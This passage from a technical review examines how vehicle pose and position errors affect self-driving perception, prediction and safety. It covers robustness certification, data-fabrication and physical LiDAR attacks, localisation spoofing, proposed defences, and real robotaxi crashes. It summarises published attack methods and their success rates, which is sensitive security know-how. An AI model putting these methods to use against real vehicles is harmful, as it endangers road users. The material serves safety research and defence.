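At the tested heading, 16% of the noisy scores are below 0.82. Because the noise blurs the detector's behaviour, a small change in the data cannot change this share abruptly. On the scale of the normal distribution, where 16% corresponds to −1 and 50% to 0, the share can rise by at most one unit for each unit of noise-scaled change. After a noise-scaled change of 1, at most 50% of the scores can be below 0.82, so the median cannot be lower than 0.82.

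The guarantee weakens quickly as the change grows. A change of 2 units of noise lowers the percentile to about 2.3, and a change of 3 lowers it to 0.13, roughly the lowest of 1,000 scores. This is why the method needs such small cells. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a large turn that changed just 100 pixel values by half their range would produce a change of 5, or 20 units of noise, and the guarantee would be worthless. *MMCert* describes another certificate for models that combine several kinds of input, but it covers only bounded changes to each input, and a turning car can easily exceed those bounds.

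The certified confidence for the whole range is the lowest guaranteed score across all cells. For boxes, the method finds lower and upper limits for each of the seven numbers that describe a box. It then calculates the smallest IoU that a box within those limits could have with the true box.

### What Huang and colleagues could certify

The certificate applies to the smoothed detector, not the original. For turns of up to 30°, the table compares the worst result the grid search found for each smoothed detector with the certified result. The figures are percentages of scenes, with the same thresholds of 0.8 for confidence and 0.5 for IoU.

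| Smoothed detector | Detected, search | Detected, certified | Good box, search | Good box, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 80.6 | 75.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| SECOND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.8 | 0.0 |
| CLOCs | 50.0 | 50.0 | 98.4 | 53.2 |
| FocalsConv | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For detection, the certified rates are equal or close to those the search found, so the method loses little. FocalsConv has a certified detection rate of 100%, but the search had already shown that its boxes were poor. CLOCs is the only detector with useful guarantees for both detection and boxes within 30°. At 10 to 15 metres, its certified rates are 61.3% for detection and 48.4% for boxes.

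Huang and colleagues certify detection and box accuracy separately. Within 30°, CLOCs has a detection guarantee in 31 scenes and a box accuracy guarantee in 33. Depending on how much these groups overlap, anywhere from 2 to 31 scenes have both guarantees, which is 3% to 50% of the total.

For boxes, the certified rate is often far below the rate found by searching for attacks. Smoothed MVX-Net kept a good box in every scene under attack, yet its certified rate was zero. Some of this gap may come from the formula for the smallest IoU. For example, the predicted box for a 4.5 by 1.8 metre car might have the right heading and height but be off by up to 0.3 metres in each ground direction and up to 10% in length and width. The worst such box has an IoU of about 0.62, but the formula guarantees only 0.30. The formula uses the smallest possible box for the overlap and the largest for the union.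 It also subtracts from the overlap all the ground outside the true box that any of the possible boxes could cover. A detector that works can therefore have a certified rate of zero because the proof is too loose.

A tighter calculation might recover some of this. *VerifIoU* (2024) presents a formal method for an image-based runway detector. Its bounds were tighter when it treated IoU as one function than when it bounded each arithmetic step separately.

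The published table also contains an error. It lists a certified detection rate of 99.71% for MVX-Net within 30°, but the search found a rate of 93.55%, and a guaranteed minimum cannot be higher than an observed result. A rate of 99.71% is also impossible with 62 scenes.

Smoothing can make a detector better or worse. Within 20°, the original CLOCs detected the car in every scene, while the smoothed version detected it in only half. Within 30°, smoothing raised CLOCs' detection rate from 3.2% to 50%. Doubling the noise used for smoothing raised CLOCs' certified detection rate within 30° to 79.0% but lowered MonoCon's from 75.8% to 30.6%, so a developer would have to choose the noise level for each detector.

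### How far the guarantee reaches

The proof assumes that the data from any two poses inside a small cell differ by no more than the data at the cell's two ends. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to prove, so they checked it by plotting the differences between images at randomly chosen poses. The plots agree with the assumption, but they cover only images, and the rotation plots use intervals of 0.06°, narrower than the 0.1° cells in the certificate.

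The assumption looks most doubtful for point clouds. Suppose a laser pulse misses a car's mirror at both ends of a cell but hits it in the middle. The recorded point then jumps from a wall 10 metres behind the car to the mirror and back, and comparing the two ends would not reveal the jump. How often this happens in cells of 0.1° would have to be measured, and the plots do not show it.

The guarantee is also statistical, with 95% confidence, because the method estimates percentiles from a sample of 1,000 noisy runs. Sampling error could therefore make up to 5% of the certificates wrong. More runs would reduce that risk, so this is the easiest limitation to fix.

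The test conditions are harder to extend. The images were 64 by 87 pixels, or 5,568 in all, while cameras on cars commonly record a million or more. If an image that size covered a 90° field of view, a car 10 metres away would be about 8 pixels wide from behind. At higher resolution, more pixels change for the same turn, so the cells would have to be narrower. The 62 scenes also come from only 15 places, all in the town where the detectors were trained. Four of those places supply 40 of the scenes, and scenes from the same place differ only in the car's colour and in whether buildings or pedestrians are present. Each certificate covers one simulated scene and does not extend to a new street, another car model or different light.

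Huang and colleagues chose the 30° limit because cars changing lanes usually turn less than that. The limit makes sense for normal driving, but it excludes a car stopped sideways across a lane, a jackknifed trailer, and the Phoenix pickup facing backwards.

Computing time is the main obstacle to covering more poses. Certifying one scene requires running the detector on 1,000 noisy copies for each of 600 cells, or 600,000 runs in total. At 20 runs a second, that takes a little over 8 hours. If heading and distance varied together, there would be 300,000 cells, and the same computer would need about 174 days. Adding 5 metres of sideways movement in steps of a centimetre would bring the total to more than 230 years. Parallel computing and larger cells in easy regions would help, but this method is still far from certifying heading, distance and sideways position together.

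A plain search may be a better choice than the certificate for a single value such as heading. Searching 6,000 headings takes five minutes per scene at the same speed, works on the original detector, and leaves gaps of only 0.01°. No driver can park a truck that precisely, so a failure narrow enough to fit between the tested headings would be of little use to an attacker. The certificate rules out such failures if its assumption holds, but it takes 100 times as many runs and applies only if the car uses the smoothed version of the detector.

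Smoothing could also be too slow for driving. Huang and colleagues call it efficient once the certification is finished, but *LipSSD* (2026), a study of more robust object detectors, describes median smoothing as hard to deploy where delays are critical. Even with 20 noisy copies per frame, a car that processes 20 frames a second would need 400 detector runs per second.

### Later work on certification

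More recent research has mostly moved the camera rather than the object. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) developed a method for flat objects such as traffic signs and road markings in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. When a surface is flat, a formula called a homography gives the exact position of each of its points in a new view. The method uses this formula to write each pixel's value as a function of the camera's movement, then bounds that function above and below with straight-line segments. A verification program checks that the network's answer stays the same for every image within those bounds. Unlike smoothing, the method needs no random samples, so it gives a formal proof rather than a 95% guarantee.

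The certified ranges are small. For a network that reads handwritten digits, Durand and colleagues certified 76% of images for camera rotations of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5°, and none for up to 10°. For traffic-sign networks, they certified no images for rotations of up to 5° or movements of up to a metre, although 178 of the checks ran out of time. For a network that decides whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of images for movements of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to 1°. A network may still classify an uncertified image correctly, but these results would give a regulator little to rely on.

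The method does not apply to a turning car, because the car exposes a different side as it turns. The formula is exact for a camera that turns on the spot, even when the scene is not flat, because the camera's rotation reveals no new surfaces. Durand and colleagues note that earlier smoothing methods by Hu and colleagues can handle camera motion in three-dimensional scenes, but need a point cloud of the scene.

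*Abstract Rendering* (2025) offers a possible way to replace the unproved assumption about small cells. It computes upper and lower limits for every pixel over a continuous range of camera poses, in scenes made of soft, semi-transparent blobs called Gaussian splats. The method also accepts a set of scenes, so it might handle a car in a range of poses. The limits become too loose when the depth order of objects is uncertain, which happens wherever a turning car starts to cover something behind it. The method handles only images, so LiDAR would need separate treatment.

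Two other recent methods certify an estimate of pose itself. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) guarantees limits on the error in a camera's estimated pose relative to a known flat target. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) extends such guarantees to all six pose values, again from a single image. Both could suit a robot that docks at a marked station, but a self-driving car must locate vehicles whose exact shape and markings it does not know in advance. *LipSSD* still describes formal verification of large object detectors as out of reach.

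Smoothing might be more useful with a different kind of noise. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) varies an image in realistic ways instead of adding independent noise to every pixel. In a task that labels each pixel of a face as eyes, lips and so on, it certified 84.27% of pixels as correct, while ordinary noise at the same nominal level certified 26.87%. These figures are not directly comparable because the two guarantees cover different kinds of change. Applying this method to vehicles would mean varying pose directly, which would require a generator that produces matching camera images and LiDAR points for each pose.

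## What happens when a vehicle is detected but put in the wrong place?

If a self-driving car detects another vehicle but puts it in the wrong place, it may brake for no reason or drive towards something it should avoid. Huang and colleagues' simulations included detectors that never lost a turning car but drew poor bounding boxes around it. The danger depends on the direction of the error and how much it grows before it reaches the planner.

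### Why overlap is a poor guide to danger

Take a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide in the lane next to the ego vehicle. If its predicted box is 0.5 metres off along its length or 0.5 metres off to the side, the IoU is

$$IoU_{length} = \frac{4.0 \times 1.8}{2(4.5 \times 1.8) - 4.0 \times 1.8} = 0.80 \qquad IoU_{side} = \frac{4.5 \times 1.3}{2(4.5 \times 1.8) - 4.5 \times 1.3} = 0.57$$

Only the sideways error may make the car appear to be in another lane. If that error is 0.5 metres, a car centred in a 3.5-metre lane would still appear to be in its lane, because it has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. But a car 0.3 metres from the line would appear to stick out 0.2 metres into the ego vehicle's lane.

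The IoU is 0.57 whether the box is too far left or too far right, but the consequences differ. A box shifted towards the ego vehicle's path can cause needless braking, while one shifted away can make a car that is already partly in the path appear to be outside it.

Lengthwise errors have the same problem. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, compare two boxes for a truck ahead, one too near and one too far, with the same IoU. The box that is too far away is more dangerous because the planner will think it has more room to stop. They propose a version of IoU that gives more weight to the parts of the true box nearest the ego vehicle. The weight of a point at distance $\rho$ is

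$$\omega = \left(\frac{\rho_G}{\rho}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\rho_G$ is the distance to the centre of the true box and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\alpha = 2$ and a car centred 10 metres ahead, a box 0.5 metres too near scores about 0.84 and one 0.5 metres too far scores about 0.76. Ordinary IoU is 0.80 for both.

Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, tested whether IoU indicates danger on real Waymo data. They enlarged the ego vehicle's box by 80% and counted any overlap with another object as a collision. They compared the collisions found using a detector's boxes with those found using LiDAR points collected over many frames. The mean IoU of the boxes was 0.903 when both methods reported a collision and 0.904 when only one did, so IoU did not indicate which collision calls were wrong.

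Their alternative, support distance error, measures the detector's error in estimating the gap between the ego vehicle and the nearest part of the object, both sideways and lengthwise, and takes the larger of the two errors. The mean was 0.114 metres for the correct collision calls and 0.162 metres for the wrong ones. This comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because the collision test also depends on where an object's edges are.

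Even a perfect box leaves some error, because cars are not rectangles. At distances of 20 to 40 metres, the mean support distance error was 0.21 metres for the detector's boxes and 0.13 metres for the human-labelled boxes.

Liao and colleagues also have evidence that a system can become safer while its IoU gets slightly worse. When they added their weighted IoU to the training of SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, the share of its planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while the ordinary IoU of its boxes dropped from 43.97% to 43.51%. The test used recorded nuScenes drives, in which other road users cannot react to the car. In Liao and colleagues' earlier closed-loop simulations, the collision rate had a correlation of 0.70 with average precision and 0.93 with a score that also accounts for whether each box covers the near side of the object.

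Planners need to know the clearance around an object, so *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* proposes rejecting any box whose nearest surface is too far beyond the object's real nearest surface. A box placed too close to the self-driving car can still pass. This makes sense for avoiding collisions with the object, but a car that repeatedly detects vehicles as closer than they are will brake too often, which can cause a rear-end collision.

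### How a wrong heading becomes a wrong path

Suppose the car in the next lane is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), parallel to the ego vehicle, and the detector gets its heading wrong by 10°. If the prediction software extends its path in a straight line along that heading, the error after two seconds is

$$d = v\,t\,\sin\Delta\theta = 15 \times 2 \times \sin 10° \approx 5.2 \text{ metres}$$

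to the side, which is more than a lane width. The table shows how quickly a small heading error matters. The last column assumes that the car starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane.

| Heading error | IoU of the box | Sideways error after 2 s | Predicted to cross the lane line after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.95 | 1.0 m | 1.6 s |
| 5° | 0.89 | 2.6 m | 0.7 s |
| 10° | 0.80 | 5.2 m | 0.3 s |

A 10° heading error and a half-metre lengthwise error both give an IoU of 0.80. After two seconds of prediction, the lengthwise error is still half a metre, but the heading error puts the car's predicted position in the wrong lane.

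Real prediction software usually relies on more than the heading of the box. It can work out a vehicle's direction of travel from its past positions, and it can use a map to treat a sudden swerve across a lane line as unlikely. The heading matters most when the software has little past movement to use, such as when a vehicle has just come into view or is about to pull away. Even a correct heading can mislead, as with the backwards-facing Phoenix pickup.

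### How small position errors grow

An error in position can become an error in speed. If a tracker's estimate is off by $e_p$ in position and $e_v$ in velocity, a constant-velocity prediction $h$ seconds ahead is off by

$$e(h) = e_p + h\,e_v$$

A box that is always 0.5 metres too far left gives the correct velocity, so the predicted path is also 0.5 metres too far left. But if the error grows from zero to 0.5 metres over half a second, the tracker may infer a sideways speed of 1 metre per second, and the prediction for two seconds ahead will be off by 2.5 metres. A Kalman filter can smooth out a jump in one frame, but a steady drift looks like real motion.

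Pose could produce such a drift without an attacker. If a detector's error depends on relative pose, a parked truck's bounding box will seem to move as the ego vehicle approaches.

Developers often do not test what happens when a detected vehicle is put in the wrong place. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that most prediction methods assume the past tracks contain no errors. Two newer studies, *Mind the Noise* (2026) and *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026), add noise to the positions, but for the car's own sensors its standard deviation is only 0.1% of the distance, or 4 centimetres at 40 metres. Noise that small represents ordinary measurement noise, so testing with it provides little evidence about the effect of a box that is half a metre off.

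*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (da Silva Martins et al., 2026) passes the tracker's uncertainty to the prediction model so that the model can rely less on doubtful positions. This should help when the boxes jump around, but it may not help much with a smooth drift, which is unlikely to raise the tracker's uncertainty much.

### PosePert: false positions in shared data

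PosePert, a digital attack published in May 2026, shows how far a small repeated error can spread. One car in a group that shares perception data falsifies what it sends, so that a victim car perceives a real vehicle slightly away from its true position.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* limited the shift to 0.5 metres per frame, applied it over three frames, and followed the error through a tracker and a model that predicts paths two seconds ahead. The shifts caused a cumulative tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which the prediction model amplified to an average of 3 to 5 metres along the predicted path.

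The paper's headline figure, an average deviation of up to 10 metres, applies to simulated data and an attacker who has a copy of the victim's prediction model. The median deviation for this attacker was only about 3 metres. An attacker who could only query the model caused average errors of 2.4 to 2.7 metres in simulated scenes.

A large deviation can be harmless, because the predicted path may lead away from the victim. In one failed attack, the prediction was off by 6.6 metres but curved away from the victim. The researchers therefore also counted how often the shifted vehicle was predicted to come within 3 metres of the victim. This happened in 19% to 50% of the simulated scenes, depending on the perception model and what the attacker knew. On recordings from real vehicles, it happened in only 7% to 11% of scenes.

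Those tests used recorded drives, so the researchers also ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, where the victim's car reacts to what it perceives. They tried two kinds of attack:

- **Move-in.** The attack shifted a car in the next lane towards the victim's lane. The victim braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 scenarios (75%), losing an average of 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second.
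- **Move-out.** The attack shifted a stopped car that partly blocked the victim's lane out of the way. This raised the risk of a collision in 4 of 10 scenarios (40%) by delaying the decision to brake. In two published examples, the victim hit the stopped car at 12 to 14 km/h.

The true rates are uncertain because there were so few scenarios. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 43% to 95% for move-in attacks and from 12% to 74% for move-out attacks. On some roads where the victim braked, the researchers repeated the test and did not get the same result. The victim was also moving slowly, at little more than 22 km/h.

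The failed attacks show what can stop an error from spreading. In one case the Kalman filter absorbed almost all of the shift. In another the false cut-in was far enough ahead that the planner did not react to it. Sometimes a correct detection between two falsified frames moved the stopped car's estimated position back into the lane in time.

The tests are also relevant to pose failures, because a tracker handles a misplaced box the same way whatever caused it. But the success rates do not apply, because PosePert's attacker chooses the size and direction of the error in every frame, while someone who parks a truck at an odd angle gets whatever error the detector makes.

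### Can a car detect the false positions?

In the driving scenarios, none of the three existing defences in the main comparison detected more than about 13% of the attacks, with thresholds set so that each would wrongly flag 5% of normal cases. One looks for areas where the combined data differ from what a car's own sensors detect. A car shifted by half a metre still covers most of its original position, so the mismatch is too small to trigger an alarm. The other two look for unusual values across the whole shared map of the scene, where one slightly displaced car hardly affects the total.

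The researchers' own defence, PoseGuard, concentrates on individual vehicles:

1. It picks out the vehicles that could affect the car's next decision.
2. It compares the position of each one in the combined data with its position according to the car's own sensors.
3. If the two disagree, it checks the data that each participant sent about that vehicle for anomalies.

PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of the attacks in the simulated driving scenes and 49% to 53% in real recordings. It also detected the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs. The figures for recorded scenes come from the third step alone, because the researchers assumed that the first two had already picked out the right vehicle.

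PoseGuard mostly detects the unusually strong signals that the full attack uses to outweigh honest participants. An attacker who accepts a lower success rate could avoid most detection by not amplifying the signals. In single-frame tests without amplification, PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of the attacks in simulated data. The weaker attack still shifted the target vehicle in 42% to 68% of cases.

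A 5% false alarm rate would also be too high if a car checked every vehicle ten times a second and braked at each alarm. The first two steps should reduce the number of checks, but the driving tests do not show how many false alarms would remain.

For a truck in an awkward pose, the third step would find nothing, since all the shared data are genuine. The second step might still help, because another car usually views the truck from a different angle and its detector may put the truck in the right place. A difference between the two cars' position estimates would then be a warning that one of them is wrong.

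However, combining views can introduce new errors. Liao and colleagues tested detectors that combine a car's sensors with roadside ones at an intersection. With ordinary IoU, the combined system scored 67.5 on LiDAR detection, against 57.0 for the car alone. With their weighted IoU, which penalises boxes placed too far from the car, the lead shrank to 55.8 against 55.1. The combined system found more vehicles but tended to place them slightly too far away.

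### Ordinary objects beside a parked car

An attacker can also use physical objects to distort a vehicle's apparent position. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed objects near a parked car to make a passing self-driving car predict that the parked car was about to move. Like Zhu and colleagues' attack, this one is location-based, but it distorts the car's bounding box instead of hiding the car.

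The researchers first tried 500 object positions in each of 100 nuScenes scenes. The objects usually moved the parked car's detected box by less than a metre in each direction. They affected its heading much more, sometimes turning it almost the opposite way. IoU does not capture such a flip, but the prediction model uses the heading to predict where the car will go.

The timing of the error also matters. The prediction models used five past states of the parked car, and the researchers altered one at a time. Without an attack, the parked car's predicted path was on average 6.3 metres from the self-driving car's planned path. Altering the latest state reduced this distance to 2.7 metres for the model Trajectron++ and 3.9 metres for AgentFormer. For AgentFormer, altering the oldest state reduced it only to 5.9 metres. Both models rely heavily on the latest position, so an error in a single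 frame can substantially change the prediction if that frame is the most recent.

In the nuScenes tests, the attack had a "collision rate" of up to 63%. This rate measures how often the parked car's predicted path crossed the self-driving car's planned path, although the parked car never moved. It does not measure actual crashes. With a smaller search for object positions, more than half of 400 planned paths changed enough to count as sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change.

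Lou and colleagues then tested the attack with two A3-sized pieces of cardboard, a parked Tesla and a test car carrying a real LiDAR. They counted a trial as successful if the planned path changed by more than a metre on average.

| Test | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Chosen positions, 5 km/h | 9 of 10 |
| Chosen positions, 10 km/h | 9 of 10 |
| Random positions | 0 of 10 |
| Cardboard 0.1 m out of place | 3 of 5 |
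| Cardboard 0.3 m out of place | 1 of 5 |
| Test car 1 m to the left or right of its expected path | 5 of 10 |

The ten trials with random positions are the best guide to accidental failures, and none caused a dangerous prediction. Ten trials are too few to rule out a rare failure, but they suggest that clutter beside a parked car is usually harmless. The attack also needed fairly precise placement. The researchers used real sensor data but ran the driving software on it after each drive, so the test car did not brake or swerve in response. The speeds were close to walking and jogging pace, and the detector, PIXOR, is dated.

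One defence uses the fact that cars cannot turn on the spot. For a car with wheelbase $L_w$, speed $v$ and maximum steering angle $\theta_{max}$, the largest possible change of heading between frames $\Delta t$ apart is

$$\Delta h_{max} = \frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan(\theta_{max})}{L_w}$$

The researchers used a wheelbase of 2.5 metres and a steering angle of 1 radian, so a car moving at 5 metres per second could turn by at most 18° in a tenth of a second. The defence flags a scene if the heading changes too quickly in at least two frames, and replaces the suspect values with plausible ones. It flagged 44.5% of the attacked scenes and reduced the collision rate from 40% to 25%. PercepGuard, an existing check on whether boxes behave consistently over time, flagged only 4 of 400 scenes.

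A heading check of this kind can only detect changes, so it misses the error when a detector consistently reports that a turned truck faces the wrong way.

### Errors in the ego vehicle's own movement

The discussion so far has assumed that the car's estimate of its own pose is correct. The software also relies on an estimate of the car's movement to interpret LiDAR data, because a spinning LiDAR records different parts of a scan at different times. At 30 metres per second, with the LiDAR turning 20 times a second, the car moves 1.5 metres during each turn. The software corrects for this by shifting each part of the scan according to where the car was when that part was recorded. If the movement estimate is wrong, the software misplaces different parts of the scan by different amounts, and other vehicles appear bent or torn.

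Li, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, used nuScenes data to simulate such errors, which false satellite positioning could cause. They divided each scan into 100 parts and changed the self-driving car's recorded position, rotation, or both. The table gives the average precision of the detector PointRCNN on cars in easy conditions, which was 47.4 when the recorded movement was correct.

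| What was wrong | Random errors | Errors chosen to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Position, about 10 cm | 17.0 | 11.7 |
| Rotation, about 0.6° | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| Both | 5.7 | 0.2 |

Position errors of up to 10 centimetres, chosen by an attacker, cut precision by about three quarters, and chosen errors in both position and rotation cut it almost to zero. Random errors caused most of the same loss, though they had a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, so about a third of them were larger than the attacker's limit. This suggests that an inaccurate motion estimate could be a problem even without an attacker. In SHIFT3D's pose searches, by contrast, random changes did much less harm than chosen ones.

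The figures combine missed cars with badly placed boxes, because a match required an IoU of 0.7. The researchers also tested the altered movements on a second detector, PointPillar++, and scored it by the distance between box centres, a more forgiving measure. Its precision for cars still fell from 80.0 to 45.0, so the errors went beyond slightly misplaced boxes.

However, the experiment probably exaggerates the risk. The labelled nuScenes frames are half a second apart, so the researchers treated each scan as lasting 0.5 seconds instead of the real 0.05. For the position error to drift from −10 to +10 centimetres in half a second, the car's speed estimate must be wrong by 0.4 metres per second. In a real scan, that speed error would cause a drift of only 2 centimetres. A 20-centimetre drift would require a speed error of 4 metres per second, which a comparison with the wheel speed should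 reveal.

### When the car is wrong about its place on the map

An ego localisation error that stays the same during a scan shifts everything on the map but does not distort other vehicles. The acceptable error depends on the road. For local streets, *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) sets limits of 0.89 metres for identifying the car's lane and 0.21 metres for keeping within it. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) allows the largest passenger vehicles an error of 0.33 metres on local streets, both sideways and lengthwise.

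In simulation, attacks have caused much larger errors. In the work-in-progress paper *WIP*, Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) studied Autoware's method for matching LiDAR scans to a stored map. The method starts from the previous estimate and looks for the best fit nearby. If some of the points that match the map, such as those from a wall, move slowly to one side, the estimate can follow them. The researchers simulated this while the car waited at a traffic light. The table shows the largest error in metres, averaged over five trials.

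| Simulated scene | LiDAR matching only | With motion sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Tall buildings | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Low buildings | 23.9 | 7.1 |
| Road with a cottage | 13.4 | 12.3 |
| Road with two poles | 8.7 | 8.7 |

The often-quoted error of more than 23 metres comes from the version without motion sensors, but a real car would have them. Even with them, the error was at least 7 metres in every scene, many times the limits above. The error can also continue after the interference stops, because each new estimate starts from the last one.

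In two driving tests, errors of about 5 and 6 metres made the car turn in the wrong place. It entered the opposite lane in one test and drove onto the pavement in the other, and both times it failed to stop at a traffic light's stop line. On the pavement, its LiDAR detected guardrails and plants, and it stopped before hitting them. Obstacle detection is therefore a useful backup, but it can't detect a missed stop line.

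*DisorientLiDAR* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much smaller errors from another Autoware test, in which the researchers removed roadside features from the LiDAR data. At the two points they measured, the position was off by 0.28 and 0.5 metres, and the heading by 1.8° and 2.9°. The heading error matters more for locating other vehicles. At 40 metres, a 2.9° error shifts a vehicle 2 metres sideways on the map, enough to put it in the wrong lane.

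In that test, satellite positioning gradually corrected the error after the car left the affected area. Lao and colleagues also hid real roadside objects from a LiDAR and tested three learned matching methods without satellite positioning. For one pair of scans, the best method's error rose from 0.13 to 5.95 metres. They had picked scans that were likely to fail, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical result.

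Both groups suggest comparing independent sources of information. A camera can check the car's position against lane markings, which false LiDAR points do not affect. It can also reveal an object where the LiDAR returns nothing. The car could also split a LiDAR scan into parts, match each one to the map separately, and check whether the results agree. Neither group tested these checks.

The simplest check may be to compare the car's apparent movement with the rotation of its wheels. Tanaka and colleagues moved the false points at 0.1 metres per second while the car stood still, so an error of 7 metres took more than a minute to build up. Software that made this comparison over a whole minute, instead of one frame at a time, could detect that the car had apparently travelled 7 metres without its wheels rotating.

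## When does a perception error lead to a collision?

A perception error leads to a collision when it lasts until the car has too little room to stop or steer away, and no other part of the system makes up for it. Several real crashes have involved vehicles in unusual positions. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that any of them was an attack.

### Real crashes

The Phoenix crashes of December 2023 are the clearest real example of trouble with a vehicle's pose. Waymo described them to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). A tow truck was driving straight along a shared centre turn lane, towing a pickup that stuck out into the travel lane to the right. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned, so it kept moving at an angle to the tow truck. The first Waymo car came up from behind in the travel lane, and its front left corner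 hit the pickup. In both crashes the vehicles were moving in the same direction at similar speeds, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo blamed the wrong prediction on a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, and does not say that the detector missed or misplaced the pickup. Waymo has not explained what path the software predicted, and its filing lists the cause as "NR", for "not reported". The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back behind the tow truck and clear the lane, but this is a guess. Waymo updated all its cars by January 12, 2024, and formally recalled the old software on 444 vehicles in February.

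Waymo called such a combination of vehicles exceptionally rare. But once the first crash had happened, the second was fairly likely, because both cars ran the same software and met the same pickup in the same pose.

In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car perceived both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear section along, so the car braked too late. This was also a prediction failure, though the bus's relative pose caused it by hiding the front section. Cruise does not explain why the software relied on the hidden section when the visible one was slowing.

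The crash caused moderate damage and no injuries, according to Claims Journal (2023), and Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles. Cruise's chief executive, quoted in The Robot Report, said the crash depended on a particular combination of positions, speed and timing. He added that the fleet had driven over a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind. But Cruise had introduced the faulty code only on January 12, ten weeks before the crash, so the miles driven before then are not evidence of how often that code would fail.

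The third case involves a driver-assistance system, which relies on the driver to watch the road. On June 1, 2020, a Tesla Model 3 drove into the roof of a delivery truck lying on its side on a motorway in Taiwan. The driver told police that Autopilot was on, that the car was travelling at about 110 km/h, and that he braked as soon as he saw the truck, according to Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck*. A report in the AI Incident Database (2020) adds that he expected the car to brake by itself. The Tesla also narrowly missed a pedestrian, according to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020).

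The driver clearly wasn't paying attention. The car's perception may have failed too, but these accounts include no data from the car, so they don't establish whether it detected the truck or even whether Autopilot was on. After a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the US accident investigator NTSB did have data from the car, which indicated that Autopilot's steering and speed control were both active. The truck in Taiwan was stationary as well as overturned, so its pose may not have been the only difficulty for the car's perception.

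Comparable cases from 2025 and 2026 also leave the role of pose unclear:

- **Zoox, April 2025.** An empty robotaxi in Las Vegas expected a car approaching from the side to keep going, so it slowed and steered right. The other car stopped, and the two collided, as Claims Journal (2025) reports. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, Zoox blames an "inaccurately confident prediction" that could occur above 40 mph. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles but does not say whether the other car's position or heading contributed to the mistake.
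- **Zoox, May 2025.** A second recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), concerned a detection failure. A stopped or very slow car could move off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. This depends on a person's posture and position, not a vehicle's pose.
- **Avride, August 2026.** According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), 223 test vehicles could veer or merge towards a vehicle in the next lane "with high confidence". The recall followed an investigation of 21 incidents. Some of the crashes that NHTSA reviewed involved stationary objects partly blocking the lane. Avride does not say whether perception, prediction or planning was at fault.

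The companies involved in the Phoenix, San Francisco and Las Vegas crashes say their cars detected the other vehicle but predicted its movement wrongly. None of these accounts establishes that a car hit another vehicle because the detector missed it due to its pose. However, most of the accounts come from the companies themselves, and a short recall filing might not mention that detection was intermittent.

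### How late is too late?

Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v$ towards a stationary truck. After it detects the truck, it takes a time $t$ to start braking and then slows at a constant rate $a$. The distance it needs to stop is

$$D = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and 33 metres while slowing down, for a total of about 43. If it first detects the truck at a shorter distance $d$, but more than 10 metres away, it hits the truck at a speed of

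$$v_{hit} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,(d - v\,t)}$$

| Distance at first detection | Impact speed | Share of original kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | no impact | 0% |
| 40 m | 6.3 m/s | 10% |
| 35 m | 10.0 m/s | 25% |
| 30 m | 12.6 m/s | 40% |
| 25 m | 14.8 m/s | 55% |
| 10 m or less | 20.0 m/s | 100% |

The first few metres of delay in detecting the truck raise the impact speed most. Braking removes the same amount of energy in every metre, so a car loses most of its speed near the end of a stop. If the car detects the truck 3 metres too late, it hits it at about 6 m/s. Each further metre of delay adds the same amount of energy to the impact.

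The margin depends heavily on speed and braking. At 110 km/h, the speed that the Tesla driver reported, the same car would need 93 metres to stop. At 72 km/h with gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², it would need 69 metres. But if the vehicle ahead is moving steadily, only the difference in speed matters. A car closing on a towed pickup at 5 metres per second needs less than 5 metres to match its speed. The vehicles in Phoenix had low relative speeds, so the wrong prediction probably lasted until shortly before each contact.

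### Why a bad pose can outlast the tracker

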